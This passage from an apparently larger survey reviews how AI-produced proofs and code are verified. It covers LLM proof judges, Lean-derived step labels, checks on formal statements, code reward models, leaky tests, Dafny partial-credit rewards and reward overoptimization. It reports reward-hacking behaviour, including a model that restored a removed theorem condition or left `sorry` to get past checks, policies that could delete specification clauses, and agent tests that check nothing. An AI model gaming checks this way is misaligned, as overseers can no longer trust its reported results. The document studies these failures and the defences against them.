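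Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, asked how much a larger model helps. They compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on three sets of olympiad proofs that experts had graded. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. It ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

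The small models rejected correct proofs about as often as the large ones, but they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often. They were also less consistent when they judged the same proof three times. Some repeated a proof's bad reasoning, and others filled in a missing argument without mentioning the gap, then approved the proof.

The researchers used this second habit in one of their prompts, which tells the judge to repair the proof and reject it if the repair is substantial. They combined eight prompts in 12 calls, accepting a proof if at least eight calls approved it. On one of the three sets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, above the frontier models. It also raised the share of proofs on which repeated verdicts agreed from 76.8% to 92.0%. The frontier models in this comparison did not use the combined prompts, so the result shows that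 12 calls to a small model can match a single call to a large one.

If only one in ten proofs were correct, a judge that correctly classified 87.7% of correct proofs and 87.7% of flawed ones would still accept more flawed proofs than correct ones.

### Training a proof judge on labels from Lean

Human graders are expensive, and their labels limit what a judge can learn. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Lean to produce the labels for a verifier that takes only ordinary language as input. The verifier labels each step of a proof and then judges the whole proof.

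The team started from about 17,800 formal theorem statements, mostly competition-style problems. For each one, a Claude model wrote a proof in numbered steps, pairing each sentence with a line of Lean that carried it out. The model never saw Lean's response, so it could not repair its mistakes, and the errors in the data were ones it had made while trying to succeed. Labelling then took three steps:

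1. Lean checked the formal lines in order. If they all passed, and a second model call confirmed that the sentences matched them, every sentence counted as correct.
2. If a line failed, the second call decided whether the mathematics or only the Lean code was at fault. It had one chance to repair faulty code without changing the mathematics.
3. If the mathematics was at fault, the sentences before the failure counted as correct, and the failing sentence and all later ones as incorrect.

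After filtering, 10,634 proofs remained, with 152,005 labelled steps. Of these proofs, 6,370 were correct.

Because the labels come from Lean, "correct" labels are more reliable than "incorrect" ones. In an audit of 99 proofs before the final filtering, another Claude model disputed one of the 52 labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Many of the doubtful failures came from mistakes in the Lean code, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction, so the team removed those categories of failure.

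This did not remove all the noise. In each of the two largest remaining categories, unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds, the auditor considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. The researchers attribute most of these to Lean failures that the second call mistook for mathematical errors. The labels for incorrect steps therefore depend on a language model's judgement as well as on Lean, while those for correct steps come from Lean alone.

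The team trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, sampling eight assessments of each proof. Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a proof with an error, the reward is

$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v$$

where $v$ is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 if not. Suppose the last two of six steps are incorrect and the verifier flags only the final one. Then $R_c = 1$, $R_i = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, so the reward is 0.65. Because the shares are multiplied, labelling every step the same way earns nothing for the steps when a proof contains both kinds. For a fully correct proof, the product is replaced by 1 if the verifier labels every step correct and by 0 otherwise.

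For comparison, the researchers used the same recipe and number of updates to train the same 4-billion-parameter model on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of shorter mathematics solutions. Both sets record correctness, so the experiment compares two sources of correctness labels and provides no direct evidence about preferences.

| Test | Untrained | Human step labels | Labels from Lean |
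|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

The tests use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row. The first row gives the share of 200 held-out proofs on which each verifier labelled every step correctly. Those proofs came from the same pipeline and the same Claude models as the training data, which favours the verifier trained on that data. The other four tests are better evidence, and that verifier scored best on three of them. The verifier trained on human labels scored best on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K and whose labels treat a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid.

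Training the model to solve problems did not make it a better verifier. A third copy of the model, trained to reach correct final answers, improved from 30.0% to 47.5% accuracy on its own validation problems. As a verifier, it scored about the same as the untrained model on LeanPRM-Bench and lower on the other four tests.

The verifiers improved proof selection only slightly. When choosing among 16 proofs of olympiad problems, the verifier trained on labels from Lean picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the one trained on human labels and 32.4% for random choice. The verifier trained on human labels accepted about 79% of all proofs, although only 30% were correct, so its choices were close to random.

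Lean's labels may not fully explain the better scores. The new data contains proofs, as do most of the tests, while PRM800K contains solutions with short final answers. The researchers did not train on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so they cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the material. Model size made little difference on LeanPRM-Bench, where the 8-billion-parameter version scored 75.0 and the 4-billion-parameter version scored 74.7.

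### Whether the formal statement is the right one

When a proof is written entirely in Lean, nobody needs to judge its steps, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one. The fact that a statement compiles is weak evidence that it does. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which a GPT-5.2 agent with tools translated 227 graduate-level statements into Lean. The results compiled 87.2% of the time but were faithful only 57.7% of the time.

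In ordinary arithmetic, n − m + m = n always holds, but in Lean's natural numbers 0 − 1 is 0, so 0 − 1 + 1 is 1. The theorem therefore needs the extra condition that m is at most n. An author can also add conditions that contradict each other. If a theorem assumes that n is below 3 and above 5, no number satisfies both conditions, and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

ProofPatch helps human reviewers find such faults. It drops each condition in turn to see whether the original proof still works, searches for counterexamples, and tests whether the conditions contradict each other. Che and colleagues ran these checks on 1,527 labelled statements, most of them machine-written versions of textbook exercises. The checks for counterexamples and contradictions flagged 47 statements, 45 of them correctly, a precision of 0.96. With unnecessary conditions included, the checks flagged 85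 statements with a precision of 0.88.

However, they found only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. The rest, like `five_c`, were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, and detecting this required comparing them with the informal text.

A language model can read the informal text. Che and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-122B whether each statement was faithful, and it was right 84.5% of the time. When it flagged a textbook exercise as unfaithful, it was right in about 90% of cases. On graduate-level material, only 40 of the 78 statements it flagged were unfaithful (51%), compared with seven of the eight flagged by the probes. Giving the model the probes' results barely changed its overall accuracy, because it already flagged most of the same statements.

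A reviewer's decision can also go out of date. If someone changes a definition, the meaning of every theorem that uses it may change, even if the theorem's text stays the same. ProofPatch records the definitions that each approved statement depends on and flags the statement for a new review if they change. In a trial on 229 revisions of Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, the researchers attached a simulated review to each of 12,898 theorems. The tool flagged 118 of them, including 78 whose own text had not changed.

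The tool also blocks changes to approved statements. When asked to prove altered, mostly false theorems, a language model once restored a missing condition instead, and several times left `sorry` in the file. The tool rejected these files.

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, combine several checks and reject a statement if any of them fails:

- **Meaning.** One language model compares the Lean statement with the original. Another translates the Lean back into English without seeing the comments, and a judge compares that translation with the original.
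- **Numbers.** A program evaluates the statement at sample points, where the mathematics allows it.
- **Empty content.** A program replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary one. If the same proof still compiles, the conditions probably contradict each other.

The table compares this method with a single verdict from GPT-5.5. The first dataset comes from the researchers' own project on special functions, where they developed the checks.

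| Dataset | Combined checks: wrong among accepted | GPT-5.5: wrong among accepted | Combined checks: correct statements flagged | GPT-5.5: correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Graduate-level | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| Undergraduate | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The combined checks accepted fewer wrong statements but flagged many more statements labelled correct. Some of these were rightly flagged. On the graduate-level set, the numerical check flagged 41 statements labelled correct, and experts found a defect in every one.

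Only the test for empty content caught a defect in a theorem about the zeros of a Fresnel integral, a function from optics. The source lists the zeros by increasing absolute value, but the Lean version assumed that their real parts increased. No list of all the zeros satisfies that assumption, so the theorem was empty. Lean accepted its proof, and every language-model judge accepted the statement.

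In another case, the Lean statement was a faithful translation of a false claim. The claim implied that a single constant C satisfies |z| ≤ C|z|² for all small z, which fails as z approaches zero. The language-model judges again missed the error, and only the numerical check caught it. This error was less dangerous than the empty theorem, which received a misleading certificate. Lean would never have accepted a proof of the false statement, so the error would only have wasted a prover's time.

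*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often certificates are misleading when nobody checks that the formal statement matches the problem. In its system, one model solves a problem, another writes a Lean statement asserting the answer, a judge compares that statement with the problem, and a prover tries to prove it. With more than one attempt, a 7-billion-parameter solver in this system solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

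In a test on 30 competition problems, the system certified 19 answers with the statement judge, and all were right. Without the judge, it certified 11, and five of those were wrong. It certified fewer because it kept the first statement that compiled, which often could not be proved. Leang and colleagues call the certificate "soft" because Lean guarantees the proof, but the statement's correctness depends on a learned judge.

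The same gap affects Lean as a training reward. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on mathematics problems without using the answer key. The policy wrote eight answers to each problem, and a pipeline translated the most common one into Lean and tried to prove it. If the proof succeeded, every matching answer earned a reward of 1.

On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that this pipeline accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge. But the pipeline accepted fewer of the correct answers, 88.0% against the judge's 96.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute the pipeline's errors to steps before the kernel check, such as translation, so the kernel is probably not why 15.5% of the accepted answers were wrong.

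When no proof was found, the system slightly penalized the most common answer and gave the others rewards that depended on how often they occurred. Suppose five of eight answers to Beth's problem are 6, two are 5 and one is 4, and the pipeline fails to prove the 6. By the published formula, each 6 gets about −0.002, each 5 gets 0.108 and the 4 gets −0.204. If 6 is correct and the proof failed because of a translation error, the system therefore rewards the wrong answer 5.

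Even so, for all three starting models, the trained policies' average scores across nine benchmarks were within 0.4 points of those of policies trained with the answer key. They were 1.0 to 2.3 points higher than those of policies trained with the language-model judge.

### Preferences among correct proofs

Mathlib's human reviewers often send back proofs that Lean accepts. A proof may be hard to read, repeat something the library already contains, or prove a special case where a general result would be more useful. Caldwell (2026), in *ProofJudge*, tested whether language models could recover these preferences. For each of 218 Mathlib declarations, the test used the version that reviewers first sent back and the one they finally accepted.

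Each of six judges scored each version separately, without being told that another existed. The judges gave marks from 1 to 10 for use of the library, use of automation, clear structure, quality of the statement, and adherence to Mathlib's conventions. They could search the library as it stood at the time. Claude Sonnet 5, the best judge, scored the accepted version higher in 80.8% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the weakest, did so in 63.5%. Random scores would give 50%. The best judge cost $1.39 per pair and the weakest about 3 cents.

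A single verdict from these judges is too noisy to rely on. When a judge was run again on the same declarations, it reversed between a fifth and nearly half of its choices. Claude Sonnet 5 had also selected the pairs, keeping those with significant differences between versions, so the test may favour differences that this model can detect.

In one example, the first version of a proof rebuilt a result already in Mathlib, and the accepted version replaced it with one line that used the existing result. Every judge marked down the first version in every run. A developer could use such scores to rank only the proofs that Lean has accepted for an agreed statement. A judge's preference for elegant writing could then affect how correct proofs are ranked, but it could not make up for an invalid step.

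## Learned judgement and test execution in code

A proof is fully written out, but a program's correctness depends on what it does with inputs that nobody may have tried. There are three main ways to check a program. A person or a reward model can read the code and judge it, a test suite can run it on a finite list of inputs, and a program verifier can try to prove that it meets a formal specification on every input.

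### One function, three checks

The Python function below should return the first position of `x` in the list `a`, counting from 0, or the length of the list if `x` is absent. Three tests follow it.

```python
def find(a, x):
    """Return the first position of x in a, or len(a) if absent."""
    for i in range(len(a) - 1):
        if a[i] == x:
            return i
    return len(a)

assert find([3, 5, 7], 3) == 0
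assert find([3, 5, 7], 5) == 1
assert find([3, 5, 7], 4) == 3
```

The function reads well and passes all three tests, but its loop never reaches the last element. The loop's limit, `len(a) - 1`, looks right because it is the last position in the list, but Python's `range` stops just before its limit. As a result, `find([3, 5, 7], 7)` returns 3, meaning that 7 is absent, when it should return 2.

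An experienced programmer who reads closely would probably notice this bug, but a hurried one might not, and a reward model trained on hurried judgements might miss it too. Voters on BigCodeArena run the program, but that exposes the bug only if someone happens to search for the last element.

A fourth test that searches for 7 would expose the bug, but a large suite might still miss it. Suppose a generator writes tests that each search a list of 100 different numbers for one of them, chosen at random. Each test has a 1% chance of picking the last number, so 100 tests would miss the bug 37% of the time. Searching a one-element list for its only element would expose the bug every time.

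A verifier needs a specification. The one below is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and adapts an example from Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*:

```dafny
method Find(a: seq<int>, x: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures 0 <= r <= |a|
  ensures r < |a| ==> a[r] == x
  ensures x !in a[..r]
```

The first clause requires the result to lie between 0 and the length of the list. The second requires any result below the length to be a position that holds `x`. The third requires that `x` does not occur before that position. When the faulty function returns 3 for the list above, the third clause is false because 7 occurs before position 3. The clause therefore has no valid proof, so the verifier rejects the function however many tests it has passed.

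| Check | Verdict on `find` | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reading by a person or reward model | Depends on whether the reader notices the loop's limit | Clear writing can hide a bug |
| The three tests | Accept | No test reaches the faulty case |
| Proof against the specification | Reject | The specification may omit a requirement |

Without the third clause, the verifier could accept the faulty function, or one that always returns the length of the list. A verifier can also reject a correct program that lacks enough proof annotations, such as loop invariants (facts that hold before and after every pass through a loop).

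### What code reward models add and miss

Tests require code that runs on its own, but most real code depends on other files or libraries. Tests of a program's output are also weak evidence of whether it is secure or easy to maintain. A reward model can score code without running it, so it can assess programs that are hard to run, and qualities other than correct output.

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained reward models on more than 350,000 preference pairs in eight programming languages. Many pairs come from GitHub commits, which record changes to a project, and the version after the commit counts as the preferred one. Several language models had to agree that the change had a single clear purpose, such as fixing a bug, and a language model then wrote a request that either version might answer. Other pairs come from programming contests or from correct programs into which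 a language model inserted bugs.

A merged commit shows that the project's developers preferred the new version, but doesn't prove that it is correct. So the labels on these pairs are closer to expert preferences than to test results.

Each pair compares two programs on one of five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security. In most training examples, the prompt names the criterion. Training adds two terms to the usual Bradley–Terry loss. One keeps training the model to predict the preferred program's text. The other penalizes the squared sum of the pair's two scores, which pushes them towards opposite sides of zero.

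The second term limits the arbitrary constant that Bradley–Terry training allows in each prompt's scores. A score above zero still doesn't show that a program is correct, because the better of two faulty programs can also score above zero. Paul and colleagues kept the term's weight small because larger weights made the models less accurate.

They also built a test with about 8,900 pairs and used it to profile more than 50 reward models. The table shows the percentage of pairs that some of these models ranked correctly.

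| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3-8B | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| Themis-RM-8B, correctness pairs only | 90.3 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
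| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |

Most existing reward models were fairly good at judging correctness but much weaker on the other criteria. A model trained only on correctness pairs showed a similar pattern, with only 58.8% accuracy on speed. Adding training pairs for the other four criteria sharply raised accuracy on those criteria without reducing it on correctness.

The comparison favours the Themis models because they were trained on pairs similar to some in the test. The same pipeline collected both, though the test commits came from different projects and later dates.

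Accuracy on correctness also varies widely around the average, depending on the kind of program. On short programs with bugs inserted by hand, CodeScaler-8B and Themis-RM-8B both ranked about 99% of pairs correctly. On bug fixes from GitHub, CodeScaler-8B ranked 76% correctly and Themis-RM-8B ranked 89% correctly.

In the hardest set, each pair has one correct program and one that passes most but not all of its tests. CodeScaler-8B ranked 43% of these pairs correctly, Themis-RM-8B 62% and Themis-RM-32B 89%. With only 37 pairs, the first two figures are uncertain by about 16 points either way, so CodeScaler-8B may be no better than chance.

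To see how the models might perform in training, Paul and colleagues had them rank 40 solutions to each contest problem. Athene-RM-70B had the best average of the existing models in pairwise comparisons, at 81.2%. But it scored only 29% on a measure of how well it placed correct Python programs in its top ten, compared with 96% for CodeScaler-8B.

On Python pairs altered to mislead a judge, accuracy fell to 58% for the Skywork model and 83% for Themis-RM-32B.

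### Training on a learned score or on tests

*ACECODER* provides a learned reward and a test-execution reward for the same problems. The learned reward comes from a model trained on about 300,000 preference pairs based on test results. The test-execution reward is 1 if a program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared policies trained with each reward on about 22,000 problems, alongside their own method. The table gives average scores on five code benchmarks, some with more than one version.

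| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| *ACECODER* reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| *ACECODER* tests | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| Tests proposed by a critic | 53.2 | 56.6 |

Training with the reward model made the base model slightly worse, while training with the tests improved it. For the instruct model, the results differed by only 0.6 points, and the reward model did better on some benchmarks. Wu and colleagues cite a fall from 91.5% to 89.0% on HumanEval as a sign of reward hacking, but that is a difference of four problems out of 164.

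A lower score for the reward model is unsurprising, because it was trained to imitate the tests and does so imperfectly. Its main advantage in this setting would be on problems that have no tests.

The method in the last row combines learned judgement with an external check. A language model called the critic reads each program and proposes a test that the program is likely to fail. A validator then checks whether the program fails it. The critic receives a reward if the program fails, and the policy receives one if it passes. For `find`, a good critic would propose searching for the last element.

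This method used 2,000 training problems and 192,000 tests, compared with 7.86 million tests for the *ACECODER* reward. But the critic needed continued training. When Wu and colleagues froze it, the share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, as the policy adapted to the kinds of tests the critic wrote.

Some rewards use neither execution nor human preferences. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on four models. A reward from static checking, which analyses code without running it, improved three of the four models and cut training time by up to half for some. But a check for malformed code would accept `find`, because it is valid Python.

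The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the reward on execution results wherever tests or a compiler can provide them, and using other signals only to supplement them. It describes one method that rewards good reasoning only if the program passes its tests.

### What a passing test leaves open

Widely used test suites reject some correct code and accept some incorrect code. In SWE-Bench Pro, models change real software projects and tests grade the results. In an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, so they reject correct code. Others cover too little of the requested feature, so they accept incomplete code. For 9.4% of the tasks, low coverage was the problem that the reviewing engineers chose most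 often, while OpenAI's automated review put the figure at 4.1%.

Tests written by AI agents may check very little. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, studied 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% had weak or no explicit checks on the program's behaviour. Such a test may run `find` without checking the result. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' changes meant to make software faster. In most of the merged changes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so they gave no evidence of an improvement.

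Even a sound test suite may not cover everything that a project's maintainers want. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review patches (proposed code changes) written by AI models. The patches addressed 95 of the 500 real software issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

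*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for how often they reject human patches. As a baseline, the maintainers reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged and accepted only 68% of them, so a rejection can reflect a reviewer's taste as well as a fault.

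Some of the rejected patches did not follow the project's style. Others broke other parts of the code or failed to fix the issue. The tests rejected fewer valid patches than they accepted bad ones. For 27 issues, maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, and they found valid patches for only one issue.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and the models could not revise their work after feedback. Newer models may do better, but there is still a gap between passing tests and meeting a project's needs. Lamb (2026) reviews contributions to Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, he reports that he still sees a lot of AI-written code that works but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom instead of the cause.

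Maintainers' decisions to merge changes aren't ground truth either. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes as for people's.

Knowing who wrote the code can also affect a reviewer's judgement. In a survey described in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 85.4% of reviewers were willing to accept a human's documentation update without further explanation once it had passed automated checks, compared with 66.9% for an AI's update. A reward model trained on merge decisions could learn this bias along with real signs of quality.

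### Training on leaky tests

A wrong program that passes a test suite will pass it every time, so training could reward the same mistake repeatedly. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) tested how much harm this does. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before seeing the results.

The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained two groups of policies with GRPO for 400 steps on the same 250 problems, rewarding one group for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra tests. The set-up was otherwise the same. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang repeated the experiment with two small models from other families.

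A program counted as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from each untrained model and calculated the problem's leakiness, the share of passing programs that were false positives. Leakiness predicted fairly well where false positives would earn rewards during training, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.81. On problems this audit flagged as leaky, 45.9% of the main model's rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

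Wrong solutions tended to pass the tests on the same problems for all three model families, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.75 between families. Repairing a weak test suite for one model should therefore help with others. Repairs can also focus on a few problems, since 18 of the 250 accounted for about half of the false positives.

The extra tests also had faults. Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives from the main model and judged 47.6% to be real bugs. Many of the others were acceptable programs that had failed because of a faulty test, an invalid input or a time limit. In the other two families, the shares of real bugs were 45.4% and 62.8%.

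Training did not measurably amplify the errors. For the main model, false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the margin of error. Of the other two model families, the share stayed flat in one and fell slightly in the other. Zhang then trained both of these families for 800 steps and again found no increase, although the experiment could easily have missed a rise of four percentage points in one of them.

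GRPO's scoring helps explain this, because it gives a correct program and a false positive in the same group the same advantage. Wrong programs get all the positive advantage only when every passing program in the group is a false positive, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching new ones.

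Stronger tests mainly made the reward more accurate. Policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than those trained on the stronger tests, but were only 0.20 points less accurate on problems outside the training set. The 95% upper bound on that accuracy difference was 0.75 points. The result applies to small models, short programs and fairly brief training. Larger agents with more ways to exploit a test suite could behave differently.

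Learned judges could catch many of the bugs that the tests had missed. Zhang asked two large language models to judge programs from two of the small policies without running them. GPT-5.6 had about a 0.96 chance of rating a random correct program above a random buggy one that had passed the original tests, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a 0.89 to 0.90 chance.

The judges were much worse at spotting false positives from stronger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 on its own programs, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, another large model, scored 0.64 on its own. They scored similarly on each other's programs, so the difficulty seems to come more from the programs than from any leniency towards their own work. This part of the study was exploratory and used a single benchmark.

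### Partial credit from a program verifier

A formal verifier can cover cases that a finite test suite misses, but its reward is hard to learn from. The policy has to write both a correct program and enough annotations for the verifier to prove it correct. With a pass-or-fail reward, the policy learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every attempt fails.

In October 2026, Ma and colleagues addressed this with a reward based on the verifier's error messages. A verifier breaks a specification down into proof obligations, which are statements it has to prove, and reports the ones it could not. The reward sorts obligations into categories, such as conditions on the result or safe access to a list. If $r_c$ is the share of obligations in category $c$ without a reported failure, and $w_c$ is the category's weight, the partial score is

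$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

A complete, valid proof earns a bonus of 2. Ma and colleagues count the obligations before the policy starts, so it can't raise its score by adding trivial ones.

If the three clauses for `find` are the only obligations, the faulty function satisfies two of them and scores 0.67. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts, of which four do not compile and score 0, two satisfy one clause, and two satisfy two. Because none is fully correct, a pass-or-fail reward gives every attempt an advantage of zero. With partial credit, the advantages for these three groups are −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51, so training moves the policy towards the attempts that satisfy more clauses.

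The bonus matters because those attempts are still wrong. If one of the two best attempts had been fully correct, it would have scored 3 and had an advantage of 2.57, while the other's advantage would have been only 0.13.

The policy could also cheat by changing what it has to prove. It could delete the third clause of the specification, or add a statement that the verifier accepts without proof, much like `sorry` in Lean. An audit therefore compares the submitted specification with the original and looks for such statements. A program that fails either check scores below any honest attempt.

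Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. In code generation, the model wrote both the program and its proof annotations. In annotation repair, it received a correct program and wrote only the annotations. The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks on which the result passed both the verifier and the audit.

| Training | Code generation | Annotation repair |
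|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.4 |
| Imitating reference proofs | 53.2 | 60.9 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Reward with partial credit | 93.5 | 76.7 |

Both rewards used the same verifier, but partial credit added 22.5 points in code generation and only 1.5 in annotation repair. Ma and colleagues attribute the larger gain to groups in which every attempt failed. This explanation is plausible, but the untrained model had almost the same success rate on both tasks, so it probably requires failures in code generation to have been more concentrated on particular problems, causing whole groups to fail together.

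In code generation, a second model trained only to repair annotations could also finish the policy's proofs. Without that model, training with the partial-credit reward still reached 88.7%, so the second model does not explain most of the gain.

A proof also covers only the program given to the verifier. In SWE-Proof, which builds on the issues in SWE-bench Verified, that program is a simplified model of the behaviour a fix should produce. The trained policy verified every held-out program in this set, but when it also had to change the real project, its patches passed the hidden tests on 72.5% of issues, up from 59.6% before training.

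## What happens to correctness when a model is trained against the score

A program verifier can rank faulty programs by how many requirements they meet, while a reward model ranks wrong answers by whatever features its training labels favoured. Small mistakes in the reward model's ranking may hardly matter on a fixed set of answers. They matter much more once a developer selects answers by score or trains a policy to raise the score, because both methods favour answers that the reward model scores too high.

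### Why an accurate verifier can fail on selected answers

Suppose a policy answers an arithmetic problem correctly 60% of the time. A verifier gives every right answer a score of 1 and almost every wrong answer a score of 0. But one answer in 500 is wrong and contains a phrase that earns it a score of 2. In random pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one scores higher 99.5% of the time, which would be an excellent result on any of the usual tests. Best-of-n accuracy nevertheless rises and then collapses:

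| Answers sampled | 1 | 8 | 32 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the selected answer is right | 60% | 98% | 94% | 82% | 45% | 14% |

The verifier is the same in every column, but a sample of 400 answers has a 55% chance of including the phrase at least once, and the verifier always picks an answer with the phrase if there is one. A perfect ranking would prevent this. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n.

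Reinforcement learning can do more damage than best-of-n selection. With best-of-n, the chance that a new answer contains the phrase stays at 1 in 500. Training gives high rewards to the first few answers that contain it, so the phrase becomes more common in the next batch and is rewarded more often.

Ordinary noise has a milder effect. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 32 answers then scores 2.93 above the mean on average, but only half of that comes from quality and the rest from error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

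With this kind of error, quality falls short of the score but keeps rising with it. Quality falls only if there is another cause, such as the rare phrase or what Gao and colleagues call extremal Goodhart, where optimization produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

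### The curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Measuring these effects with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

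They measured how far optimization had moved the policy by the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

For best-of-n, a formula gives the divergence directly, provided that no two answers have the same score:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For best-of-32, the divergence is 3.466 − 0.969 = 2.497 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), so $d$ is about 1.58. Divergence grows slowly with $n$, and even for best-of-1,000, $d$ is only 2.43.

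The gain in gold score over the initial policy followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly overoptimization reduces it.

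The slope of the best-of-n curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. At twice that distance, the gain is zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a gain of $\beta$ times that distance. This formula can't hold for very small changes to the policy, because the curve's slope at $d = 0$ is infinite.

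The next table uses made-up coefficients, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, which put the best-of-n peak at $d = 2$.

| Answers sampled | 4 | 32 | 147 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ | 0.80 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 3.16 |
| Gain in gold score | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

With these coefficients, best-of-32 achieves 96% of the possible gain, and sampling a few hundred answers too many loses little of it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it still held for up to 60,000.

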